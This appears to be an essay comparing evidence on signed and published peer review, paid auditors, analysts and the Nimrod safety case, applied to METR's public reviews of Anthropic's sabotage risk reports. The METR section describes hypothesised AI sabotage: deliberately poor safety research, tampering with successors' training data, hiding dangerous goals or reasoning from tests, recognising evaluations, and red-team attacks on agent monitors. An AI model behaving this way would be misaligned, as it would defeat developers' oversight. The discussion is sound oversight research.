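After allowing for the trend over time, the team found that publishing reports had no significant overall effect on willingness to review, recommendations or time taken. Reviewers accepted 43.6 per cent of invitations before the pilot and 30.9 per cent during it, but the decline may have begun before the pilot, and acceptance also fell at five comparable journals that kept their reports private. The pilot was not a randomised trial, but its results agree with the BMJ's test of publication. Together, they suggest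 that publishing reports does little harm if reviewers can choose whether to be named.

Only 8.1 per cent of reviewers agreed to put their name on the published report, and their recommendations were much more favourable than those of the other reviewers. They made this choice after finishing the review, so signing cannot have changed what they wrote unless they had planned to sign from the start. Reviewers were probably more willing to sign when their review was favourable.

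van Sambeek and Lakens (2021), in *Reviewers' Decision to Sign Reviews is Related to Their Recommendation*, found the same pattern at journals where signing is more common. At two Royal Society journals, 37 per cent of 4,186 first-round reviews carried a name. Signed reviews recommended rejection 2 per cent of the time and unsigned ones 10 per cent. Put the other way round, reviewers signed nearly half of the reviews that recommended acceptance and about one in ten of those that recommended rejection. At PeerJ, where van Sambeek and Lakens could see only the editor's decision, reviewers in all the subject areas were less likely to sign when the paper needed major revisions.

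Both publishers release reviews only for papers they have accepted, so most of the harshest reviews are missing from these figures. The open-access publisher PLOS also has access to its own unreleased reviews. Morton reports in *Looking back on four years of Published Peer Review at PLOS* that the more critical a PLOS reviewer's recommendation is, the less likely the reviewer is to sign, whether or not PLOS publishes the paper.

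Signed reviews may be kinder because generous people are more likely to sign, or because the same person signs kind reviews and leaves harsh ones unsigned. *Which peer reviewers voluntarily reveal their identity to authors?* (Fox, 2021) provides some evidence for the second explanation. It covers more than 4,000 reviews for the journal Functional Ecology, where reviewers can choose to tell authors who they are. Few of the reviewers who signed did so every time, and they were more likely to sign when they rated the paper highly. Ratings in signed reviews were nearly half a point higher on a four-point scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Identifying reviewers weakens peer review, study suggests*.

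There is less evidence that signers are more senior. Kiermer (2021), in *Open reviewer identities*, reports that when Nature let reviewers of accepted papers be named, career stage made no obvious difference to who agreed. In an informal blog survey, Zwaan (2016) found that among respondents who favoured publishing reviews, those with tenure worried less about being identified. But tenured respondents were about twice as likely to oppose publishing reviews. Readers of one blog are a poor sample, so I would not put much weight on either survey result. Gender made a clearer difference at Functional Ecology, where men were 1.8 times as likely to sign as women.

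The number of reviewers who sign varies widely between journals. The table includes an older PLOS count from Seiver and Atkins's *Assessment of Signing Peer Reviews in Principle and in Practice*.

| Journals | Period | Signed | Who could see the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional Ecology (Fox) | 2003–05 and 2013–15 | 5.6% | Authors |
| Three PLOS journals (Seiver and Atkins) | 2013–16 | 7.7% | Authors |
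| Five Elsevier journals (Bravo and colleagues) | To 2017 | 8.1% | Anyone, with the report |
| PeerJ (van Sambeek and Lakens) | 2012–19 | 38% | Anyone, with the report |
| PeerJ's main journal (Kiermer) | Six months in 2021 | 28% | Anyone, if the authors publish the reviews |
| All PLOS journals (Morton) | 2019–23 | 15%, rising to 21% | Anyone, if the authors publish the reviews |
| Nature trial (Kiermer) | From 2016 | 55% | Anyone, without the report |

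These rates are not strictly comparable, because some cover every review and others only the reviews of published papers. The highest rate comes from Nature, which at that time printed reviewers' names but not their reports, so reviewers could take credit for helping with a paper without readers seeing any of their criticism. The EMBO Journal publishes the reports and encourages reviewers to sign them, but almost none do.

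PeerJ's signing rate seems to have fallen as the journal grew. It was 43 per cent for the first 1,214 articles, and van Sambeek and Lakens suspect that the earliest reviewers were unusually keen on openness. The first volunteers to review safety cases publicly would probably also be those most comfortable with signing, so a good response in the first year would be weak evidence of how reviewers would respond in the fifth.

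### Why people decline to sign

In a survey of 2,359 reviewers at three PLOS journals, Seiver and Atkins found that 16 per cent said they usually signed. Among those who usually did not, some said that anonymity let them be more honest or that they feared retribution. Many others had never been asked to sign or did not see the benefit, and journals can easily address these last two reasons. PLOS's signing rate roughly doubled between the 2013–16 count and 2019, when PLOS started to offer published reviews with optional names, although the two counts cover different sets of journals.

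Ross-Hellauer, Deppe and Schmidt (2017), in *Survey on open peer review*, asked almost 3,000 people about different kinds of openness, and naming reviewers was the least popular. About half thought it would make peer review worse, and almost two-thirds thought reviewers would be less likely to criticise strongly. Sixty-seven per cent expected fewer people to agree to review, and 74 per cent wanted reviewers to decide for themselves whether to be named. Yet more respondents thought that naming reviewers would improve the quality of reviews (44 per cent) than thought it would not (35 per cent). These answers can be reconciled, since a review can be careful and well argued and still stop short of saying that the paper should be rejected.

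Economists also support publishing anonymous reports more than signed ones. *Open science, closed peer review?* (Charness, Dreber and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 802 experimental and behavioural economists conducted in 2020 and 2021. Fifty-five per cent favoured publishing anonymous reports and 22 per cent opposed it. For signed reports, 27 per cent were in favour and 50 per cent were against. The team notes that economics is a fairly small discipline, where naming reviewers may have different effects, and that even an unsigned report often contains clues to its author. Both points apply more strongly to frontier AI safety. If only a few dozen people could have written a particular critique, leaving it unsigned will do little to hide its author from the developer.

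Survey answers may exaggerate what people would do. Van Rooyen and colleagues noted from their earlier work that more reviewers say they would refuse a hypothetical change than refuse it when it happens. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a literature review, found that studies of the reviews themselves are also mixed. In one study, mandatory signing made no appreciable difference to how often reviewers hedged. In another, a very small survey in software engineering, most respondents said they wrote more "bland and cautious" reviews when they were not anonymous.

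Reviewers may have reasons to stay anonymous other than fear of the authors. van Sambeek and Lakens suggest that some may be hiding a conflict of interest, and that others may worry about having praised a paper that later turns out to be badly flawed. The worry about misplaced praise is probably minor in most academic fields, but it could be serious for safety cases, because someone who signs an approval may have to explain it after the model has caused harm. That would give reviewers a reason to be stricter, or to avoid approving anything, and the journal trials do not show how strong that reason would be.

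### Reviewers with no income at stake

The people in these studies seldom depended on the authors for income. At the BMJ, the editors chose the reviewers, and most were doctors or academics judging work by people who neither employed nor paid them. Kiermer says reviewers who sign usually fear retaliation through hostile reviews of their own papers or grant applications, or being passed over for talks and prizes. These harms are real but uncertain and mostly small.

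They also seem to have been rare, or at least rarely reported. The BMJ sent a yellow card out with papers so that authors and reviewers could tell the editor in confidence about any harm open review had caused. It received one report in nearly five years. Van Rooyen and colleagues cautioned that reviewers in general medicine come from a very wide pool, so feuds are less likely than in a small research community. A reviewer who lost an invitation or a job because of a review would probably not have known to report it.

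None of the trials tested signed reviews of a reviewer's own customer or employer. An evaluation company that publishes a damning review of its main customer faces a much larger and more obvious loss than a journal reviewer does, and so does an employee who criticises their employer's flagship model. If reviewers soften their verdicts to avoid awkwardness with strangers, it is reasonable to expect them to soften more when their income is at stake, but there is no sound way to estimate how much more from the psychiatry journal's 15 percentage points.

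The trials are also harder to apply to safety cases because, in most of them, signing mattered because it told authors who had criticised them. A developer that hires an evaluator already knows which company is doing the work, and often which people. An employee's managers know who wrote an internal review. These reviewers have largely lost their anonymity towards the developer before anyone decides whether to publish their names, so they may also have lost whatever candour it protects.

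The closest match is therefore the BMJ's trial of posting reports online, in which the authors knew every reviewer's name and only the public audience changed. Publication made little difference. If the same holds for paid evaluators, adding their names to a public report would do little to reduce its candour, though it might not have been very candid to begin with.

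## Reviewers paid by those they review, in other fields

Auditors are paid by the companies they audit, and stock analysts need access to the managers of the companies they assess. Researchers have measured how ties like these affect what reviewers report. Some of these reviewers sign their work, so the evidence is also relevant to what signing can achieve when reviewers still depend on those they review.

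### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator an audit every year. Each plant chooses its auditor and pays them directly. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports the readings. The rules are strict on paper, where auditors need a new certificate every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for filing a false report.

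Before running an experiment on this system, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues talked to regulators, auditors and plants, who all agreed that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but honest sampling and lab tests at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

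The team worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, picked at random, in 2009 and 2010. There were four changes:

- Random assignment: the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the choice. It could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
- Payment from a common pool: the researchers raised the money and paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, enough to cover real measurements.
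- Re-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year only, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

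Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors at these plants had reported 7 per cent of readings for fine particles in the air as above the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to appear compliant but not so low as to look suspicious.

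| Fine-particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant under the old rules and about 5 per cent under the new ones. Many firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it audited a plant under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the change.

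Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. This pattern fits the behaviour of the regulator, which seldom threatened to close a plant slightly over the limit but usually threatened closure or cut off the utilities when a plant was more than ten times over. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report would have had serious consequences, and a critical review of a safety case would probably need consequences too if it is to change what developers do.

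Each plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing the changes separately would have taken many more plants, and some would probably have done little alone. If the regulator had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. If it had only added re-checks, auditors would still have wanted a reputation for leniency because plants still chose whom to hire. Random assignment would not have helped much either if the fee had stayed too low to pay for the measurements.

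The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other plants, just when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the money mattered, but the researchers had also just shown auditors how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings, and learning that they were being scored may have had its own effect. Auditors who had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

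Naming a reviewer makes them more careful only if someone is likely to find out that the report is wrong. Auditors under the old rules cheated even though the regulator knew which firm had filed each report and could take away its certificate. They had little reason to worry, since the regulator thought the reports useless and barely looked at them. However, the experiment did not test naming, and the audits went to the regulator rather than the public.

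A review system for safety cases could copy the re-checks by having a second team repeat a random sample of the capability tests. That would catch invented or careless results, but it would not show whether the developer had drawn its red lines in the right place, because that can't be measured. Random assignment would also need adapting. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping an auditor with a client for more than a year where the auditor first has to learn a complicated business, and a frontier AI system probably takes similar time to learn.

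The new rules also did nothing about plants that avoided the audit altogether. About 30 per cent of plants in each group filed no report in the first year, and under the old rules the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file. If developers can decline to be reviewed, choosing reviewers well will not help with those that most need review.

Similar problems appear in richer countries and more technical fields. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia on two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. That is a reason to ask whether an evaluator receives income from a developer and what share of its total income comes from that developer.

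### Audit partners who have to give their names

Audits of company accounts offer a more direct test of naming reviewers. The company being audited pays an accounting firm, and a senior member of that firm, the engagement partner, leads the audit. The United Kingdom began requiring the partner to sign the audit report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. The rule did not change who hired or paid the auditor.

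Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year of signatures with the year before, and compared British companies with others in the United States and Europe. Audit quality can't be observed directly, so they looked for signs of it. One was abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that rests on accounting judgements and that its business does not readily explain. Large abnormal accruals can mean that managers have manipulated the figures. After signatures became mandatory, abnormal accruals fell and companies were less likely to meet an earnings threshold, which they often do by adjusting their accounts. Audit fees also rose.

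Auditors also issued more qualified reports, which state publicly that they cannot fully endorse the accounts, once they had to sign. Of the findings in these studies, this is the closest to showing that people will sign criticism of a paying customer. In the journal trials, however, signing made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection. A plausible reason is that a journal reviewer has little to fear from signing a favourable report, while an audit partner who signs off bad accounts may have to answer to investors and regulators. Signing a safety case review might work more like signing an audit, but only if reviewers expect to be held responsible for a mistaken approval.

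A weakness of the British result is that the first signed reports came soon after the 2008 financial crisis, when many companies' accounts were in worse shape and auditors had other reasons to be careful. Comparing British companies with foreign ones removes that problem only if the crisis affected both groups in much the same way.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, considered a similar rule in 2009. Accounting firms objected that partners were already accountable and that signing would expose them to more lawsuits. After years of argument, the board settled on a compromise. Since 31 January 2017, the firm has had to name the partner on a separate form, which the board publishes on its website. The firm has up to 35 days to file the form, and the audit report still carries only the firm's signature. By then Australia, China,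 France and Germany had been putting the partner's name in the report for decades, according to *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*.

The American rule had much less effect, if any. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) first compared audits of the same companies just before and just after the rule. (Li also co-wrote the British study.) Abnormal accruals and the estimated risk of misstated accounts fell, but auditors seemed to make more mistakes in their opinions on companies' internal controls. Audit fees also rose.

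The team then checked whether similar changes had happened at companies where the rule should have made no difference. One comparison group was large companies that had already identified their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting. Another was companies whose auditors had reported shortly before the rule took effect. Relative to these groups, eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant change, but companies did recognise bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose by about 4 per cent relative to the first group, but not relative to the second.

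The American study had a null result, but its estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the plausible range for the change in abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The British study had found a fall of 0.041 relative to comparison companies, so an effect that large is unlikely in the American case.

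The difference has at least three possible explanations. The first is where the name appears. A partner who signs the report is vouching for it personally, while being named in a form on a regulator's website can feel like paperwork. Investors may also not have noticed the forms. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that early studies did not find a significant market reaction to them. But the Netherlands also made partners sign the report, and a study by Blay and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found no substantial change there, so a signature doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

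American partners may also have had less room to improve. They already faced inspections by the PCAOB and the threat of private lawsuits, whereas the United Kingdom does not allow class actions. Their own firms also monitored them. In *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that, before American partners' names were public, partners were often replaced after a company they audited had to correct its accounts, even on their audits of other companies that may not have known about the mistake.

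The third possibility is that the British estimate partly reflects the choice of comparison. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found higher audit quality and higher fees in the first year of the American rule. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an early version of that study only compared the years before and after, and most of the apparent improvement disappeared when they added American comparison groups. Carcello and Li did use comparison groups, so this objection does not refute their result, but their groups were in other countries with different rules. Cunningham and colleagues could not separate the effect of the form of disclosure from the effect of partners' existing accountability.

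Naming can also make reviewers too cautious. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors issued more warnings that a company might not survive after the American rule took effect, and that more of these warnings were false alarms. The rule may not be the cause, because a new accounting standard on such warnings arrived at about the same time. Cunningham and colleagues left the warnings out of their study for that reason. If the effect is real, reviewers who sign safety cases might also raise more unfounded objections to protect themselves. For a system that could cause mass harm, some extra false alarms would be acceptable, as long as developers and regulators still took the objections seriously.

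An audit client already knows who is doing the work, as does a developer that hires an evaluator, so these rules mainly changed what the public could see. The evidence from auditing suggests that naming paid evaluators might help where the signature goes on the report itself and where reviewers were not already answerable to anyone else. It would be unwise to rely on this instead of changing who selects and pays the reviewer.

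### Analysts who need to ask questions

Stock analysts face a different kind of pressure. They usually work for brokerages and publish recommendations to buy or sell a company's shares under their own names. The company does not pay them, but its managers choose who can ask questions on earnings calls, and the answers can help an analyst make better forecasts.

Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, used call transcripts to see which analysts got to ask questions. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask one. Analysts who downgraded a company lost access compared with those who changed their recommendations in other ways, but only if they were less prestigious.

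Transcripts record who asked a question, not who tried to, so some analysts may have lost interest in a company after downgrading it. But *Casting Conference Calls* found similar behaviour over a longer period than Mayew's 2002 to 2005 calls, and in the United Kingdom, Canada, France and Japan as well as the United States. An earlier draft of the paper, *Playing Favorites*, gives the example of Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap. Eleven analysts covered the company, but only a select few got to take part in its April 2007 call.

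Companies that disproportionately called on optimistic analysts to ask questions later had more disappointing earnings and had to correct their accounts more often. Companies with the most to hide may therefore be the most careful about who questions them. If a developer gives access only to friendly reviewers, that alone is reason for some suspicion, whatever the reviewers conclude.

Access to managers is valuable enough to affect analysts' careers. *Do Analysts and their Employers Value Access to Management?*, a paper presented at ABFER's 2016 annual conference, studied analysts whose brokerages had closed. Those whom companies had often invited to ask questions early in calls did better in the job market than colleagues from the same brokerage. The paper attributes this partly to skill and partly to connections with managers.

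Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, studied a period before American regulators restricted what companies could tell selected analysts in private. Some analysts started with an optimistic forecast and cut it to a pessimistic one before the company announced its results, which let the company beat expectations. These analysts made more accurate forecasts overall and were less likely to lose their jobs. Ke and Yu see this as the reward for pleasing managers. A reviewer's accuracy therefore does not prove independence, since the access that improves it may depend on being agreeable.

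Analysts already sign their work, so managers know whose access to cut off. Pooling fees would not solve this, because the companies don't pay the analysts. For safety cases, the terms of access would have to be fixed before the review starts, and a critical verdict could not be allowed to affect access to the next model. In Gujarat, the plants had to use whichever auditor the researchers assigned. A developer with no such obligation could agree to pay reviewers through an independent pool and still give its critics less time with the model, fewer documents or no invitation next time.

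The finding on prestige also matters for who should go first. An established researcher with a secure post can probably criticise a developer and keep some access, while a small evaluation company or a younger researcher may not be able to. If signing is voluntary, most signed criticism will probably come from established researchers.

### Payments to medical editors and reviewers

Medicine has unusually good records of who receives money from industry. Open Payments, a US federal programme, requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors and publishes them in a database. Wong, Avalos and Callaham (2019), in *Industry payments to physician journal editors*, found that 64 per cent of 333 senior editors at 35 highly cited medical journals received payments between August 2013 and the end of 2016. Harlianto and Harlianto (2024), in *Health Care Industry Payments to Editorial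 Board Members of Major Neurosurgery Journals*, found payments to 54 per cent of 634 board members at ten journals between 2017 and 2022.

JAMA published a similar study of journals' peer reviewers in 2024. All of these studies count financial ties but don't measure their effect. A doctor who has taken a company's money may judge its trials as strictly as anyone else, and a paid lunch may matter less than a large consulting contract. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare what paid and unpaid reviewers said about the same papers, but most journals keep those reports private.

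Open, signed review would make that comparison possible. Once a reviewer's name is public, anyone can look up the payments and read the report with them in mind, without relying on what the reviewer chose to declare. This helps readers even if signing does not change what the reviewer writes. But readers would learn much less from a signed review of a safety case without a register of what the developer had paid the reviewer or the reviewer's employer.

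### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had touched a hot surface in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and had no fire protection. The aircraft had a safety case, and an outside organisation had been involved in checking it.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister with long experience of aviation law, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, a defence company, produced the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's own Nimrod team produced the third, so the ministry that operated the aircraft also wrote part of the argument that it was safe. QinetiQ,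 another defence company, acted as independent adviser.

The Nimrod safety case was the best opportunity to catch serious design flaws that had been in the aircraft for years. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He held BAE Systems substantially responsible and gave QinetiQ a share of the blame. BAE Systems responded that nobody would ever conclusively determine the cause of the accident, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Even if that is true, the safety case failed in its purpose because it missed the main hazards.

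QinetiQ was external to both parties that wrote the safety case, so it would have met the most basic test of independence, but that did not make its check a good one. Random assignment and a common pool deal with reviewers who have a reason to overlook problems. They do less about reviewers who don't check carefully enough, which is why the Gujarat auditors also faced re-checks.

After the deaths, the Nimrod inquiry publicly named and criticised ten individuals from the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes. People who expect such scrutiny have a reason to be careful, but it comes only after a disaster. A signed review published at the time would have given other engineers a chance to object while the aircraft was still flying, where military secrecy allowed it.

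A reviewer of an AI safety case could show how thoroughly they checked it by listing the documents they read, the tests they repeated and the parts of the argument they did not examine, and signing that list along with their verdict. A reviewer who had read only a summary would then have to say so or lie in public.

In November 2004, while the safety case was being written, a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Version-linked review does not require anyone to reopen a safety case after an incident, so a review system would need a rule that certain incidents trigger a new version and a new review.

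In December 2009, the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). They included a new approach to safety cases, an independent authority for military airworthiness and a new system of duty holders, who are personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft.

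## METR's reviews of company risk reports, 2025 to 2026

METR has probably come closer than anyone else to reviewing AI safety cases in public. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anyone can read all five, and the reviewers do not work for Anthropic. But only one review names its reviewers, and Anthropic could check all five before publication.

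| Published | What METR read | Days to publication | People named | Anthropic's rights before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report, draft of 26 October | 69 | None | Check for confidential information; no changes |
| 12 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, versions of 11 February and 3 March | 29 and 9 | None | Redaction and veto; one point reworded |
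| 8 May 2026 | Automated research section of the February report, as of 27 April and with expected edits | 63 | None | Redaction and veto; neither used |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August report, internal version | 50 to 80 | Three | Redaction and veto; neither used |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research section of the August report, private version | 85 | None | Redaction; METR describes the important cuts |

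Each wait is counted in days from when Anthropic shared the material that started the review. The exceptions are October 2026, counted from the month printed on the report, and November, counted from the day METR's staff began working at Anthropic. Most of these waits are longer than F1000Research's averages, but METR's reviews are also far longer than a typical F1000Research report. The main review from March 2026, for example, is 25 pages long.

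In 2025 METR also reviewed OpenAI's experiments on the risks of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. METR advised on the experiments' methods and did not judge a finished risk report. On 23 October 2025 it published details of its recommendations and of how OpenAI had followed them up, much as F1000Research asks authors for a point-by-point reply. OpenAI had already released the models in August. Developers cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, so a review of such a model that appears after release can only help with later decisions.

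### The pilot review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* was the company's first report of this type. It assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both already in public use, might commit sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own against its developer's intentions and contributes to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, deliberately do poor work on safety research or tamper with its successors' training data. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. They described the report as practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy.

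Anthropic published two reviews with the report: an internal review signed by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which names no reviewers. Because Anthropic chose to publish the internal review, we can't infer from the two signatures whether an employee would sign a review that the company would rather keep private.

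METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that a model might pursue bad ends without writing down any of its reasoning, and Anthropic's tests could then miss it. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the models' abilities were limited, and said the possibility only slightly reduced its confidence that the risk was low.

The review took ten weeks, and METR spent part of that time checking things the report left out. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Such training could teach a model to leave problems out of its reasoning. A reviewer who had seen only the public text would have had no reason to ask about this. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure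 may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against what its employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the official answers. METR could not directly verify some of Anthropic's figures. Most of the review therefore relied on Anthropic answering honestly, and METR would probably not have caught a developer determined to mislead it.

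Readers learned less about what the review had changed. METR sorts its objections by severity:

- Minor: very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.
- Significant: casts real doubt on a claim, but METR does not think it affects the main conclusion.
- Critical: likely to affect the main conclusion.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published review lists nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new, so more than half of the original objections no longer appeared. METR published only the final review, so readers could see how many objections had been removed but could not identify all of them.

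Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it had removed from the report. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut and judged the cuts reasonable. It recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information on how much more powerful the newer models were than earlier ones, and Anthropic added a partial description. F1000Research has no such procedure because it expects authors to release their data. A public safety case would need one, since readers cannot tell whether the argument depends on a passage they cannot see.

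### Two reviews of one report

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the model added little risk along each of eight routes to catastrophe, such as tampering with training data or influencing decisions inside a government. Four general claims supported the argument, including that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. The report was structured much like a safety case, with separate claims supporting a main conclusion, so METR could rate it claim by claim.

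The review went through two rounds in a month:

- 11 February: Anthropic shared a draft of the report, including passages that it planned to remove from the public version.
- 25 February: METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review.
- 3 March: Anthropic sent back a revised report.
- 4 March: METR submitted a review of each version for Anthropic to check.
- 12 March: METR published both reviews.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the February version of the report, and a second METR review with the same title covers the March version. METR rated 15 claims in each.

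| | February version | March version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims METR agreed with | 9 | 10 |
| Claims METR mostly agreed with | 5 | 4 |
| Claims METR was uncertain about | 1 | 1 |
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Issues settled in private | 3 | 2 |

METR dropped two significant and six minor issues because of the revision. One significant issue was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from one stage of training, while METR thought other stages could produce them too. The other was that the report did not clearly state which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The minor issues included two statements that Anthropic had made without giving reasons.

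The revision removed about a third of the objections but neither of the two main ones. METR still thought that Anthropic's tests might miss bad behaviour, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. It also still thought that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. In both February and March, the one claim METR was uncertain about was that the model could not hide dangerous goals from the tests. METR changed its level of agreement with only one of the 15 claims.

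METR's two reviews show whether Anthropic's revision dealt with the main objections, because the second ends with a list of every objection METR dropped. F1000Research's counts do not show this. The list does not explain how Anthropic answered each objection. Anthropic might have added evidence or deleted the sentence METR had criticised, and a reader would have to compare the two versions of the report to find out.

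On the day METR published its review, readers could not yet read the text it covered. According to METR, Anthropic had yet to update the public report, and METR expected the new text to resemble the March version in content but perhaps not in wording. METR promised another review if the differences mattered. F1000Research avoids this problem by publishing the new version before anyone reviews it.

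METR recommends that readers use its review of the February version. Its only stated reason is that this review covers the report "as originally received", but there are good arguments for the choice. By March, Anthropic had METR's comments and had acted on some of them, so someone who read only the second review might credit Anthropic with catching problems that METR had found. The first review is the better guide to the quality of Anthropic's own work, and so to how far to trust a later report that no outsider has checked.

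The second review is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the current argument is sound. F1000Research gives that question more prominence by printing each reviewer's latest status in the citation. For a safety case, both reviews matter. The decision about a model should rest on the latest version, but a developer whose first drafts repeatedly have serious gaps probably has a problem that revisions will not fix.

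### Answers that readers cannot see

METR asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points in the February report. Anthropic's answers led METR to withdraw three minor objections and downgrade a significant one to minor. METR marks each of these cases in its review, so readers at least know that the exchange happened.

For two of the three withdrawn objections, METR gives the gist of Anthropic's answer in a sentence. The third concerned a change in how the model behaved when people asked it to help with safety research, and METR had wanted to know the cause. METR writes that Anthropic provided some information about the cause and that this was enough to settle the matter. It doesn't say what the cause was, so readers who had the same doubt have to trust METR that the answer was good.

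Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability to misbehave unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had flaws nobody had noticed. A developer that expected all its answers to be published might have been less willing to volunteer this information.

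A public review system could keep some of that candour by letting the developer answer questions in confidence, as long as the reviewer then published each question, how the answer affected the verdict, and as much of the answer as the developer would release. METR did most of this in March. F1000Research's public replies would work less well when an honest answer contains a trade secret.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked both reviews before publication. As a result, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between two models. METR reported that this was the only redaction and that none of its major conclusions depended on it. In the first review, METR wrote that the training changes were "significant enough" to prevent strong assurance from the older model's behaviour, but in the second it changed this to "plausibly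 significant enough". Readers can see this small difference only because METR kept both versions online.

Anthropic could also veto publication. It did not, but readers cannot judge the effect of a veto from published reviews, because blocked reviews never appear. METR's one safeguard was that it could tell people throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have noticed if no review followed. METR described the veto as part of a pilot and hoped to limit Anthropic to redactions in future.

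The veto might also have influenced what METR wrote. Anthropic already knew who was on METR's small team, because the team had discussed the report with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, so leaving the team members' names off the review hid them only from the public.

Two weeks after the March reviews, METR published the results of a different type of check, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, ran a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, these were direct tests that did not depend on the developer's description of its systems.

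### A conclusion without enough support

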